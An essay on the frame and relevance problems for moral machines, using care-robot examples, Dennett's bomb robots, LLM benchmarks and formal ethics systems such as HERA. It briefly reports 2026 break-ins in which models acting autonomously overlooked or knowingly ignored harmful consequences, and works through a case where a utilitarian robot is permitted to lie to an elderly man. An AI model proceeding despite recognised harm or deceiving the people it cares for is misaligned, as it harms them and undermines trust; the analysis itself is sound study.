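Adding a general law that the concentrator runs only when the lead is plugged in makes things worse. After the robot unplugs the lead, the axiom implies that the concentrator is running and the law implies that it is not. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that the resident is well. The designer has to change the axiom itself by adding "and a ≠ unplug" to the final bracket. The same lead may also power the resident's bedside alarm and the fridge where she keeps her insulin, so the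 designer has to trace those connections too.

It would be less work if the program could derive indirect effects from general laws. Suppose the law is that the concentrator runs exactly when the lead is plugged in and the switch is on. The lead is unplugged, the switch is still on, and the robot puts the plug back. The law would then hold if either the concentrator started or its switch flipped to "off". A program that only minimizes the number of changes cannot choose between these outcomes, so it cannot conclude that the oxygen will come back. People know that electricity drives the machine and does not move the switch, but the law specifies only which facts go together, not which cause which, so the designer has to supply the direction of causation separately.

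Fikes and Nilsson had met a simple form of this difficulty with their boxes. STRIPS can work out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and add this fact to its list. If the robot then pushes one box away, that fact is no longer true, but it is not on any action's delete list. Fikes and Nilsson had the program store each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on, so that it could stop relying on the derived fact when one of those basic facts was deleted. The same method would have saved the resident's oxygen if somebody had recorded that the concentrator depended on the lead.

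### A rescue that fails

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated it by asking what could go wrong with their telephone call. Somebody might have torn out the page or inked over the number, the telephone company might have printed it wrongly, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. They could add premises to exclude each of these, but they could also keep inventing new ones indefinitely.

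The problem matters more if the resident has collapsed and the robot is phoning a nurse who lives next door. Its designer has specified that such a call succeeds exactly when the robot has a working phone and the nurse is at home. Both conditions hold, so the robot proves that help will come and therefore does not call an ambulance as well. But the nurse has put her phone on silent and misses the call.

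McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding an operator for what normally happens. A program could then infer from "the call normally gets through" that the call will probably get through, unless it had information to the contrary, for example that the phone system was broken. They warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless. They also doubted that it made sense to attach a probability to every statement, because people seldom have the information to do so.

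A consequentialist robot already needs probabilities, and they help here because one number can cover many obstacles that nobody has named. Suppose there are 50 unlikely obstacles to the call, each with a 0.2% chance of occurring. The chance that none occurs is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. The designer doesn't need to think of any of them if records show that about one call in ten fails. If a successful rescue is worth 100 and a failed one 0, the call is worth about 90, and the robot has a reason to look for a second way of getting help.

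But a single probability of failure isn't enough for choosing a backup plan, because the robot also needs to know what is likely to cause the failure. Suppose it plans to ring the nurse's husband if she doesn't answer. If his phone also fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, the chance that both calls fail is only 1%. If the usual cause is a fault in the robot's own phone, though, the chance is close to 10%, and the robot would do better to bang on the wall.

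### When the designer's list is incomplete

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". That is fair if the designer knows which actions can occur and what they do, because several methods can now express this without listing everything that stays the same. That condition is demanding. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 1996) describes Reiter's kind of solution as applying to worlds where actions happen one after another and the designer has fully specified each of them. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list similar limits for a basic version of the situation calculus, which excludes hidden actions by outsiders, unnamed events and simultaneous actions.

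Researchers have extended the method to remove some of these limits. For instance, the designer could add "the daughter unlocks the front door" to the actions in the axiom for locks. While she is in the house, the robot can then prove only that the door stays locked unless she unlocks it. This conclusion is more accurate, but to choose an action the robot also needs an estimate of how likely she is to unlock the door.

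The assumption that the list is complete makes omissions more dangerous. With effect axioms alone, the robot could not prove that the front door was still locked, and a cautious program would have treated this as a reason to check. Successor state axioms let the robot prove that the door is locked. Suppose the resident's son installs an electronic lock that opens whenever the power fails. Lespérance notes that designers have to work out the successor state axioms again whenever they introduce new actions or effects, but nobody has told the designer about this lock. Unless someone revises the axiom, the robot will go on proving that the door is locked during a power cut.

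The omissions probably also favour action over inaction. A designer gives a robot the ability to unplug a lead because this is useful, so the benefit is on the list of effects from the start. Designers tend to discover harmful side effects later, often because they have happened to someone. A robot that maximises expected value using such a list will therefore tend to overrate the actions available to it.

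Reiter's method is compact only if few actions affect each fluent, which depends on the fluents the designer chooses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated a related point by inventing the "fridgeon". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined every particle in the universe as a fridgeon whenever his fridge was switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle. Logicians can represent this change in a single line, and a sensible designer would leave fridgeons out. But a moral machine needs fluents such as "the resident is safe", which almost anything can change, including a moved chair, an open window or a wet floor. An axiom for the resident's safety would have to mention most of the robot's actions and the circumstances in which each is dangerous.

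The designer could instead define safety in terms of simpler facts about chairs, windows and floors, and let the robot derive whether she is safe. The axioms would be shorter, but the designer would still have to know which simpler facts can endanger her. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* suggests that the ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which fluents. A robot in an unfamiliar house would have to decide this itself for everything it finds there. It would therefore also face the relevance problem, which is how to tell which of the countless possible effects are worth considering.

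## How can a machine tell which consequences matter?

Much of the philosophical interest in the frame problem goes back to a story in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not realise that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb, and the bomb goes off.

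Its designers build another robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The next robot, R2D1, has a method for telling relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off again while it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, adding each one to a list of things to ignore as soon as it finds it.

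R1 had a reasonable goal and all the facts it needed, but never combined two of them. R1D1 had the opposite problem of deducing too many consequences. Every plan has endlessly many true consequences, and no rule of logic requires a machine to deduce the ones involving explosions first. Sorting consequences by relevance doesn't help R2D1, because it has to deduce each one before it can label it irrelevant, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labelling too.

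These robots only have to look after themselves. A consequentialist robot would have to consider more, because almost any effect might matter to somebody. For example, even the noise of its wheels would matter if a baby were asleep next door.

### Knowing everything except what to think about

McCarthy and Hayes used the name "frame problem" for the narrow question of how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. Dennett used it for the broader relevance problem, which Hayes called "the whole pudding", and apologised for doing so. Solving the narrow problem does not solve the relevance problem. With a successor state axiom, R1D1 could prove in one line that the walls keep their colour, but it would still have no reason to consider the bomb before the walls.

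Dennett shows how much an agent has to know by describing how he makes a midnight snack. He needs to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that the turkey will travel with the plate. He also knows that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. By his estimate, people know trillions of such things and hardly ever think of them. Yet if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would not have made the sandwich. The difficulty is staying sensitive to facts like these without checking each one every time.

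A machine with better forecasts would still have to work out which consequences matter. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has perfect knowledge of the probability of every effect it could detect. In the expected-value formula, this means the robot knows every P(s | h, a). The probabilities below are Dennett's, and the values are invented.

| Possible result of pulling out the wagon | Probability | Value | Contribution |
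|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels make an audible noise | 0.7864 | 0 | 0 |
| The door opens inwards | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| There is a live elephant in the room | 0.000004 | −1,000 | −0.004 |
| The bomb stays on the wagon | 0.997 | −1,000 | **−997** |

The row that matters is easy to pick out in a table of four rows, but R1D1's table would have millions, and Dennett asks how the robot is supposed to find it there.

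Under the formula, an effect is relevant to a choice if leaving it out would change which action comes out best. But to apply this definition, the robot has to find the effect and evaluate it, which is the work that identifying relevant effects was supposed to save. The definition gives a criterion of relevance, just as consequentialism gives a criterion of rightness, but the robot still needs a procedure for finding the relevant effects.

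The designer also cannot solve the problem just by adding rules about relevance to a logical system. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who pointed out that every added axiom lets such a system prove more theorems. The system would still derive all the useless conclusions, and would also derive that they are useless. Dennett thinks a machine needs to ignore most of its stored information without first looking through it.

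A designer could try having the robot reason backwards from what it values. To protect its battery, R1 would work out that an explosion could destroy it, then check for explosives nearby and find them on the wagon. This is an improvement, because the robot never has to consider the colour of the walls. It works so neatly because R1 values one object. A robot protecting an elderly resident would have to consider falls, cold, fire, burglars, missed tablets, bad news and loneliness, each of which has many causes, so its search would spread out backwards instead of forwards.

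Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving machines stereotypes of common situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A care robot's script for a spilled drink might direct its attention to the cloth, the glass and the resident's slippers. This is enough on most days, but if the water has reached an extension lead, the script is harmful because it keeps the robot's attention on the slippers and away from the lead. Dennett accepts that such systems behave sensibly while the world fits their stereotypes, but says that otherwise they resemble insects misled by their instincts. A designer then has to add a patch for that case.

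Dennett suggests that a good snack-making robot should at least be surprised to find that somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf. A moral machine could treat surprise as a sign that its script no longer fits the situation, a check that takes little computation. But some harms give no sign. If the robot unplugs the resident's medicine fridge, the kitchen will look and sound much as usual.

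### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a more drastic conclusion, most famously in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that some mental processes, such as detecting the edges of objects, draw only on a small, fixed stock of information, whereas anything a person knows might bear on what she should believe. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on her beliefs as a whole, for instance on how simple they would be if she accepted it.

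Suppose the care robot has recorded that there is grapefruit juice in the fridge. The juice is irrelevant to the resident's safety until her doctor prescribes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Grapefruit juice can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood to a harmful level. The robot could hardly have marked the juice as dangerous in advance, because the juice is harmless on its own.

Applied to the prediction of consequences, the argument goes something like this:

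1. Whether a consequence matters can depend on anything the agent believes, and on its beliefs taken as a whole.
2. A computer program processes symbols according to their own form, a few at a time.
3. The bearing that one belief has on all the others is not part of its form.
4. So a program has to go through everything it believes, or else risk missing something important.
5. Going through everything takes too long.
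6. People reliably find what matters in good time.
7. So people do not find it by running a program of this kind.

Premise 5 is plausible even for a fast machine. A robot that knows a million facts and can check one per microsecond can check them all in a second. But the juice matters only in combination with the drug, so the robot would have to check pairs of facts, and checking every pair would take nearly six days.

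The thesis *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that Fodor's argument depends on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy. If the norm is that an agent must take account of everything relevant, people fail it too, and premise 6 is too generous. Dennett similarly observes that people who have carefully planned how to move a piano still get stuck on the stairs. They get by because they remember stories about other people's mistakes and keep checking how things are going.

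This seems a good reply to the claim that no program could do what people do. It is less useful to someone building such a program, who wants to know why people do as well as they do, for example why a doctor who prescribes simvastatin usually mentions grapefruit.

Premises 2 and 5 also assume that the program works through its beliefs more or less in sequence. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses an alternative from Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. In their model, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's message to all the others. No central process has to go through a list. A process that holds information about grapefruit can stay inactive for years and respond when "simvastatin" appears in the workspace.

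That gets rid of the queue, but something still has to determine how strongly each process competes, so that a response to smoke wins over a response to a crooked picture. In people, evolution and experience have presumably set these strengths. In a machine, the designers or the training would have to set them, and if they were set badly, the machine would attend to trivial things like the picture instead of the smoke.

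Emotions may be part of how people tell which consequences matter. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that they help people with the frame problem by making a few features of a situation stand out. The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a suggestive case in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Much like R2D1, a patient with damage to the front of the brain spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates. When Damasio finally proposed one of them, the patient agreed at once.

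A robot doesn't need feelings to do the same. Its designer could install a few alarms, for heat, falls or cries of pain, that interrupt whatever else it is doing. These alarms have to be quick to check, so they are better suited to harms that are easy to detect and would miss, for example, that a resident has stopped phoning her friends.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that researchers had partly created this problem by assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour. An experienced carer often does seem to see at once that something is wrong, without looking anything up, but cannot see a harmful interaction between the juice and the drug that has not happened yet. Brooks's robots, which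 used the world as its own model, had the same limitation.

### Beavers's moral frame problem

Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, raises a "moral frame problem" against both utilitarian and Kantian machines, and treats it as a major reason engineers fail to implement either theory. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen were just as pessimistic. They found it "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" to start from theories like these, according to a review of their book *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

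For a utilitarian machine, the objection is that any further effect could change the total utility, so the machine can never determine that it has considered enough effects.

A Kantian machine also has to make predictions, but about a world that has never existed rather than about what a particular act would lead to. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) explains one of Immanuel Kant's tests as imagining a world in which everybody acts in the same way, and rejecting the act if nobody could live in that world. According to the paper, consequentialism uses the outcomes of the actual situation, while theories of duty use "universalised outcomes".

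A machine that applies Kant's rule also has to describe an act before it can universalise it. In 1958 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained that the rule was useless without some way of determining which descriptions of an action are relevant. Suppose R1 tests the principle "When I need my battery, I will pull out the wagon it is on." Everybody could act on that without making the world unliveable, so R1 pulls out the wagon, and the bomb comes with it. The test might have given a different answer if R1 had included the bomb in the description. But R1 would have needed to realise that the bomb mattered, which it had failed to do in the first place.

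A Kantian could answer that R1 did nothing wrong, because it acted on an innocent principle and did not intend the explosion. This may defend the theory, but the explosion would still harm anyone in the corridor.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic that evaluates an action together with the agent's purpose. The logic is partly meant to reduce how much moral intuition people have to write into the machine. Including the purpose narrows the choice of description, since R1 must now test "pull out the wagon in order to save the battery". But R1 still has to decide which circumstances to add, and the purpose of saving the battery does not by itself establish that the safety of people in the corridor is relevant.

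So Beavers is right that the relevance problem affects both theories, but it doesn't follow that engineers should prefer another one. Beavers describes the field as moving towards hybrid and virtue-based systems, but a kind robot still has to notice that somebody needs kindness, and a prudent one has to notice the bomb. The problem therefore affects every moral machine that has to find the important facts for itself.

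A machine may also not need a general solution. An automatic pill dispenser can get by with a short list of facts about doses, allergies and drug interactions, which pharmacists can draw up in advance. A short list is enough mainly because the dispenser stays on the counter and can only affect people by releasing a tablet. A robot with arms and wheels can affect far more, even if its official task is just as narrow. Briggs placed a robot in an extremely limited domain, a room with towers of soda cans, and its programmer still had to keep adding inferences.

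An adequate filter for important effects would have to be much more reliable for grave effects than for trivial ones. Suppose each action a care robot considers has 1,000 effects it could evaluate, and two of them matter. A filter that catches 99% of the important effects and wrongly lets through 1% of the others would leave the robot about 12 effects to evaluate. But if the robot considers 50 actions a day, the filter will miss about one important effect every day. That is tolerable if the missed effect is a ring left on the coffee table, but not if it is an interrupted oxygen supply. To make the filter more reliable for grave effects, its designer would need some idea of which effects those are.

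### Can general principles capture what matters?

Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* that the relevance problem supports two claims about ethics itself. The first is that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture what people morally ought to do, and the second is that people can master morality without such principles.

Both claims belong to a dispute between generalists, who think morality consists of general principles, and particularists, who doubt it. A particularist might point out that the pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse. On this view, whether pleasure counts for or against an act depends on the rest of the situation, much as the danger of grapefruit juice depends on the prescription.

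We can get from the relevance problem to the two claims in roughly these steps:

1. People are good at judging what is relevant in an unlimited variety of situations.
2. Decades of attempts to write this skill down as general rules have failed.
3. The best explanation is that the skill does not consist in following such rules.
4. Moral judgement depends heavily on the same skill.
5. So people can be good at moral judgement without having exceptionless principles in their heads.
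6. If moral competence does not need such principles, there is less reason to think that morality has them.

The step to 6 looks weakest, at least against consequentialism. Chemical laws that hold for every loaf determine whether bread rises, yet bakers judge dough by touch and could not write down how. Similarly, the right act could always be the one with the highest expected value, even if nobody could write rules for recognising which facts affect that value. The torturer's enjoyment is a better objection to some versions of consequentialism, but it is a moral objection and would be just as strong if computers had no trouble with relevance.

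The argument is more worrying for a theory made up of duties, each with its own exceptions, because the principles themselves have to mention the relevant facts. If no finite list of exceptions is complete, such a theory has no single formula for deciding the cases that the list leaves out.

Step 5 seems plausible, and it matters more to designers. A machine might learn to judge relevance from many cases, as people do, without anyone writing down the principles. But then nobody could check the principles. The designers would have to test the machine on further cases and hope that these resembled the ones it would encounter in use.

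### What language models learn from text

Large language models learn in roughly this way. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After a sentence about pulling out a wagon with a bomb on it, writers tend to describe the explosion rather than the colour of the walls. To predict such texts well, a model has to learn what people find worth mentioning.

These models also fit poorly with premise 2 of Fodor's argument. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, the influence of each word depends on the words around it, and the model compares many words at once. It has no list of beliefs to go through. "Grapefruit" can therefore have one effect in a prompt about breakfast and another in a prompt about simvastatin. The model is still a computer program, so if it judges relevance well, then a program can do so even though nobody can state its rules. That would undermine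 Fodor's conclusion but is compatible with what Horgan and Timmons say about moral principles.

Text covers consequences unevenly, though, because people seldom write about things they take for granted or harms that nobody noticed. A model that has learned which consequences people mention may overlook the ones they leave out.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) directly tests whether a language model can pick out the relevant facts in a situation. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts about the city. They include an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, delayed trains, mimosa in bloom, flashing windows in a distant building and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which facts affect the trip and which it can ignore,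 and suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

The other task concerned the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a machine's symbols can get their meaning if it only relates them to other symbols. Oka invented an object, the "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model had to make up a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its warmth related to its absorption of light.

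Oka gave both tasks to 12 models, one of them also in a compressed version, without any worked examples. Each answered five times. GPT-4o then marked the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. These are some of the average scores out of 60:

| Model | City guide | Kluben |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
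| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Oka concludes that some of the larger models may be acquiring the abilities needed to give meaningful and stable answers to both problems. They clearly did better than the small ones. But one of the tested models also did the marking, and Oka had no human markers to compare it with. The compressed version of Phi-3 mini scored nine points lower on the city task, and Oka suggests that slight differences in wording might explain the drop. If so, the marks depend considerably on wording as well as relevance.

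A more basic limitation is that the prompt contains all the facts the model has to sort. R2D1's method of checking everything would work well on a list of ten facts. Dennett's robots had to find one important fact among everything they knew, before a bomb went off, and nobody had told them that their task was to judge relevance.

The task also measures relevance to a route, which is different from moral relevance. One of the ten facts is that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, so a good route avoids it. A consequentialist guide would presumably also warn the people inside, but none of the six criteria specifically rewards a model for considering them.

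### Updating the state one action at a time

In a different kind of test, the model must work out what is true after a set of actions. A puzzle might describe several trucks, crates and depots, have truck 2 drive to depot 0, and require the model to judge whether every statement on a list is now correct. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) found that models' mistakes in such puzzles resembled the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

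Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action didn't affect, or failed to change one that it did. Wu and Liu connect this with the frame problem. Sometimes the model missed an indirect effect. For example, when the robot moved a block from on top of another block to the table, the model updated the block that moved but not the lower block, which now had nothing on top of it. This is the same kind of error as in the oxygen concentrator example, with less at stake. Models also judged possible actions impossible, either because they overlooked that an action's conditions had been met or because they invented conditions that weren't in the puzzle. GPT-4o mini was especially prone to inventing conditions. A care robot with this fault might decide that it can't phone for help.

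Wu and Liu's method, ProRAC, prevents many of these mistakes by splitting the task into steps. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. It then receives one action at a time, together with the current state and a description of what each kind of action requires and does. It checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. It answers the question only after the last action. The method uses no separate logic program.

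On simple puzzles about stacking blocks, with at most five actions, all three models that Wu and Liu tested reached 100%. The results were less even on a harder set with up to 19 actions. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

| Puzzle and type of question | Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, effects of actions | GPT-4o | 45.5 | 91.3 |
| Mystery, effects of actions | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2 | 100 |
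| Depots, state of the world | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| Grippers, effects of actions | GPT-4o mini | 84.6 | 59.6 |
| Visitall, state of the world | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 53.3 |

Simpler prompting produced some of the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.3% on the effects questions in Mystery when it saw two worked examples and reasoned step by step in a single answer. The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, often did worse with ProRAC than without it. Wu and Liu also found errors in the answer key of the harder set and corrected those they could identify.

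Each new state depends on the previous one, so mistakes carry forward. If a model updates the state correctly 99% of the time, it has about an 83% chance of getting through 19 actions without an error. At 95%, the chance is 38%.

The drop in Visitall likely happened because the starting state lists every connection between locations. Wu and Liu think the models had trouble picking out what they needed from so much detail. ProRAC deals with the frame problem by writing out the full state, including whatever hasn't changed. That works for a few trucks and crates, but the full state of a real house would be far longer than any Visitall puzzle, and the model would again have to find the part that matters.

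The puzzles also describe what each action does, so they test whether a model can keep track of known effects. A designer who left the oxygen concentrator out of the description would learn little from a perfect score. Wu and Liu argue that models which fail at toy problems are even less likely to succeed in the open-ended real world. This warning is reasonable, but it may not hold for every kind of mistake. A language model has been trained on far more text about oxygen and electricity than about numbered crates, and might well account for the concentrator even if nobody had mentioned it.

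### Having the knowledge and using it

Much stronger models have since replaced all of those that Oka and Wu and Liu tested, so their scores are not a reliable estimate of how often a current model would make the same mistakes. The scores do suggest that the relevance problem doesn't rule out competent machines in principle. Unlike R2D1, a general-purpose program can sort the important from the unimportant in an ordinary description without anyone having written rules for it.

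The best recent evidence about harm comes from the break-ins of 2026, in which models were acting on their own rather than answering test questions. Like R1, which had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, Claude Mythos 5 made little use of some signs during its task, although it could recognise them when researchers asked. The comparison isn't exact, because some models in the follow-up experiments identified the relevant consequence and went ahead anyway.

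Dennett's snack example suggests a better test than listing facts and asking a question about them. A researcher could give a model an ordinary job, such as freeing a socket for the vacuum cleaner, along with a long record of the household. In one version, the record would mention in passing that the socket powers the resident's oxygen concentrator; in the other, that it powers a lamp. The model should behave differently in the two cases without being asked about safety. The researcher would also have to count how often the model objected to unplugging the lamp, because a model that objects to everything would pass the oxygen version but be useless in practice.

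In the meantime, a designer could have a separate copy of the model check each plan before the model acts. The copy would see the plan and the household record, but not the first copy's reasoning, and would say who might get hurt and how. This is the backward search from values again, except that the model's reading replaces a designer's list. It requires an extra answer before every action, and it relies on a general question bringing up the same facts as a specific one. Asking "Does anything important run from this socket?" almost gives the answer away, but only someone who already suspects a problem with the socket would think to ask it.

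## How do formal systems turn predicted effects into a moral verdict?

If somebody has already worked out whom an action would affect and how, the rest of a utilitarian calculation is easy. In 2005 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented a program that does only this remaining part, and called it Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. The user lists the people whom each action would affect. For each person, she estimates how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be (from 2 down to −2), how many days it would last and how likely it is. Jeremy then calculates

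Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

over everybody affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the resident's daughter is wondering whether to take her mother to a family wedding, and enters these invented estimates:

| | Her mother | The daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take her | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | **1.1** |
| Leave her at home | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | **−0.2** |

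Jeremy recommends the wedding. But the daughter has forgotten that a long day out might exhaust her mother. If there is a 50% chance of three mildly unpleasant days afterwards, that adds −1 × 3 × 0.5 = −1.5, the total for going falls to −0.4, and Jeremy recommends leaving her at home. (The formula has room for only one effect per person, so the daughter would have to enter her mother twice.)

The Andersons argued that a machine could follow act utilitarianism at least as well as people do, because it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, need not favour friends, and can prompt the user to consider more actions. They treated gathering the information as a separate problem for AI research. That division is reasonable, but the daughter needed help remembering the exhaustion, not doing the sum, which was easy enough to do herself.

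### HERA's causal models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that, unlike Jeremy, stores the connection between an action and its effects. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") takes as input a causal model that a person has written. The model lists the actions and their possible consequences, with an equation for each consequence that specifies what brings it about. It also gives the utility of each consequence and what the agent intends by each action. HERA uses the equations to work out what would be true after each action, then applies a moral principle to the result.

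In one of their examples, a care robot is trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The model contains this chain:

lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → good health

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health has 5 and poor health has −5. Lying therefore has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying has a total of −5. HERA's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total, so the robot may lie. The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to Mr Smith's health and not a side effect.

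To test whether one thing causes another, HERA removes the first from the model and checks whether the second disappears. This can give odd results. In another example, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so removing the throw from the model doesn't save him. By this test, the throw does not cause his death, and double effect permits it. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) separates several questions that such a test treats as one, including whether an outcome would still have happened without the action and whether the action made it unavoidable.

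HERA makes predictions in a modest sense, since it derives the result that lying leads to good health from a chain of smaller links. But a person wrote every link, and the links hold without exception, so Mr Smith always believes the lie and exercises. The model doesn't include the possibility that he sees through the lie and ignores the robot the next time it reminds him to take a tablet.

Lindner and colleagues say that one limitation is that these models must be built by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that an agent cannot change its causal graph when it gets new information or moves to a new environment.

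HERA can also represent uncertainty about values, though. In a toy example, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are good. It initially assigns a 50% probability to baking being permissible under the utilitarian principle. Seeing somebody praise a cake doesn't change this figure, because killing might still be better. Seeing somebody condemn a death raises it to 80%. These observations inform the robot about what people value without changing its beliefs about cause and effect.

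### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, show how a sensible-looking model can go wrong. They used Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, to model a smart home that can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. There is a fire, it is dark, and people can leave only if they can see. The designers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and "lights on" a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

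The home had to follow the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. It refused to evacuate because having the lights on counted as a bad consequence and was also a means of getting people out. A utilitarian version would have calculated 10 − 1 = 9 and evacuated.

Dennis and Fisher admit they hadn't fully understood the conditions of the doctrine when they wrote the model. They argue that a designer therefore can't rely on users' approval of a model, since many people would have missed the same problem. Their preferred repair only moves the −1 from "lights on" to a further consequence, the use of electricity, so that having the lights on becomes a harmless means and the electricity becomes a side effect. The house, the fire and what would happen there stay the same in the model.

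### Three treatments and two ideas of the good

Some earlier programs had the moral answers more or less written into them, according to Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They wanted the program to do the moral reasoning itself, and divided the work among four models:

- an action model simulates what happens after each action;
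- a causal model records which events led to which;
- a model of the Good gives each event a value;
- a model of the Right applies a principle and permits or forbids the action.

The action and causal models contain no ethics. They use the event calculus, a logic in which once an event makes a fact true, it usually stays true until another event makes it false, much as in Reiter's successor state axioms. Some events happen automatically once their conditions hold.

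In the test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease. The first three columns show what each treatment would do to 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed | Survivors minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | **60** |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | **20** | 40 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills.

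If the doctor thinks curing is good and killing is bad, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha kills more people than it cures and Gamma uses the deaths as a means. Berreby and colleagues then replaced this model of the Good with one based on the right to life, under which any event that affects people without killing them is good. Although the predictions are the same, act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha, the treatment that cures the fewest patients.

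The program derives 30 of Gamma's cures from the programmer's rule that the deaths provide organs. But the programmer entered the other 20 cures directly, and the death and cure rates are also facts in the code. Whoever ran the medical trials did the difficult forecasting, and the program treats the results as exact, although the number of deaths in a real group of 100 would vary.

### Judging a whole plan

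A good result sometimes requires an unpleasant first step, which a program might forbid if it judged each action separately. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply moral principles to whole plans. A designer describes the conditions and effects of each action, gives utilities to facts, and can include outside events that occur at fixed times. The program runs the plan to find its final state, sₙ. The value of a state, u, is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that are true in it. On the utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if and only if

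u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

Suppose the resident is ill because she needs insulin, which is in a locked glass cabinet, and nobody can find the key. The robot can break the glass and then give her the insulin. With invented values, these are the reachable states:

| Plan | Cabinet | Resident | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | intact, 0 | ill, −10 | −10 |
| Break the glass | broken, −2 | ill, −10 | −12 |
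| Break the glass, then give the insulin | broken, −2 | well, 10 | **8** |

Breaking the glass makes things worse at first, but the full plan leads to the best reachable state. It is the only plan the utilitarian principle permits.

Lindner and colleagues also define a do-no-harm principle. It forbids a plan that ends with some harm if the agent could have avoided that harm by skipping part of the plan. If the robot skipped breaking the glass, the cabinet would be intact, so the principle forbids the full plan. It permits doing nothing, because nothing the robot did caused the resident's illness. A stricter principle, based on Asimov's First Law, forbids any plan that ends with a harm which some other plan would have avoided. It forbids all three plans here, since doing nothing leaves the resident ill, the other two leave the cabinet broken, and both harms are avoidable.

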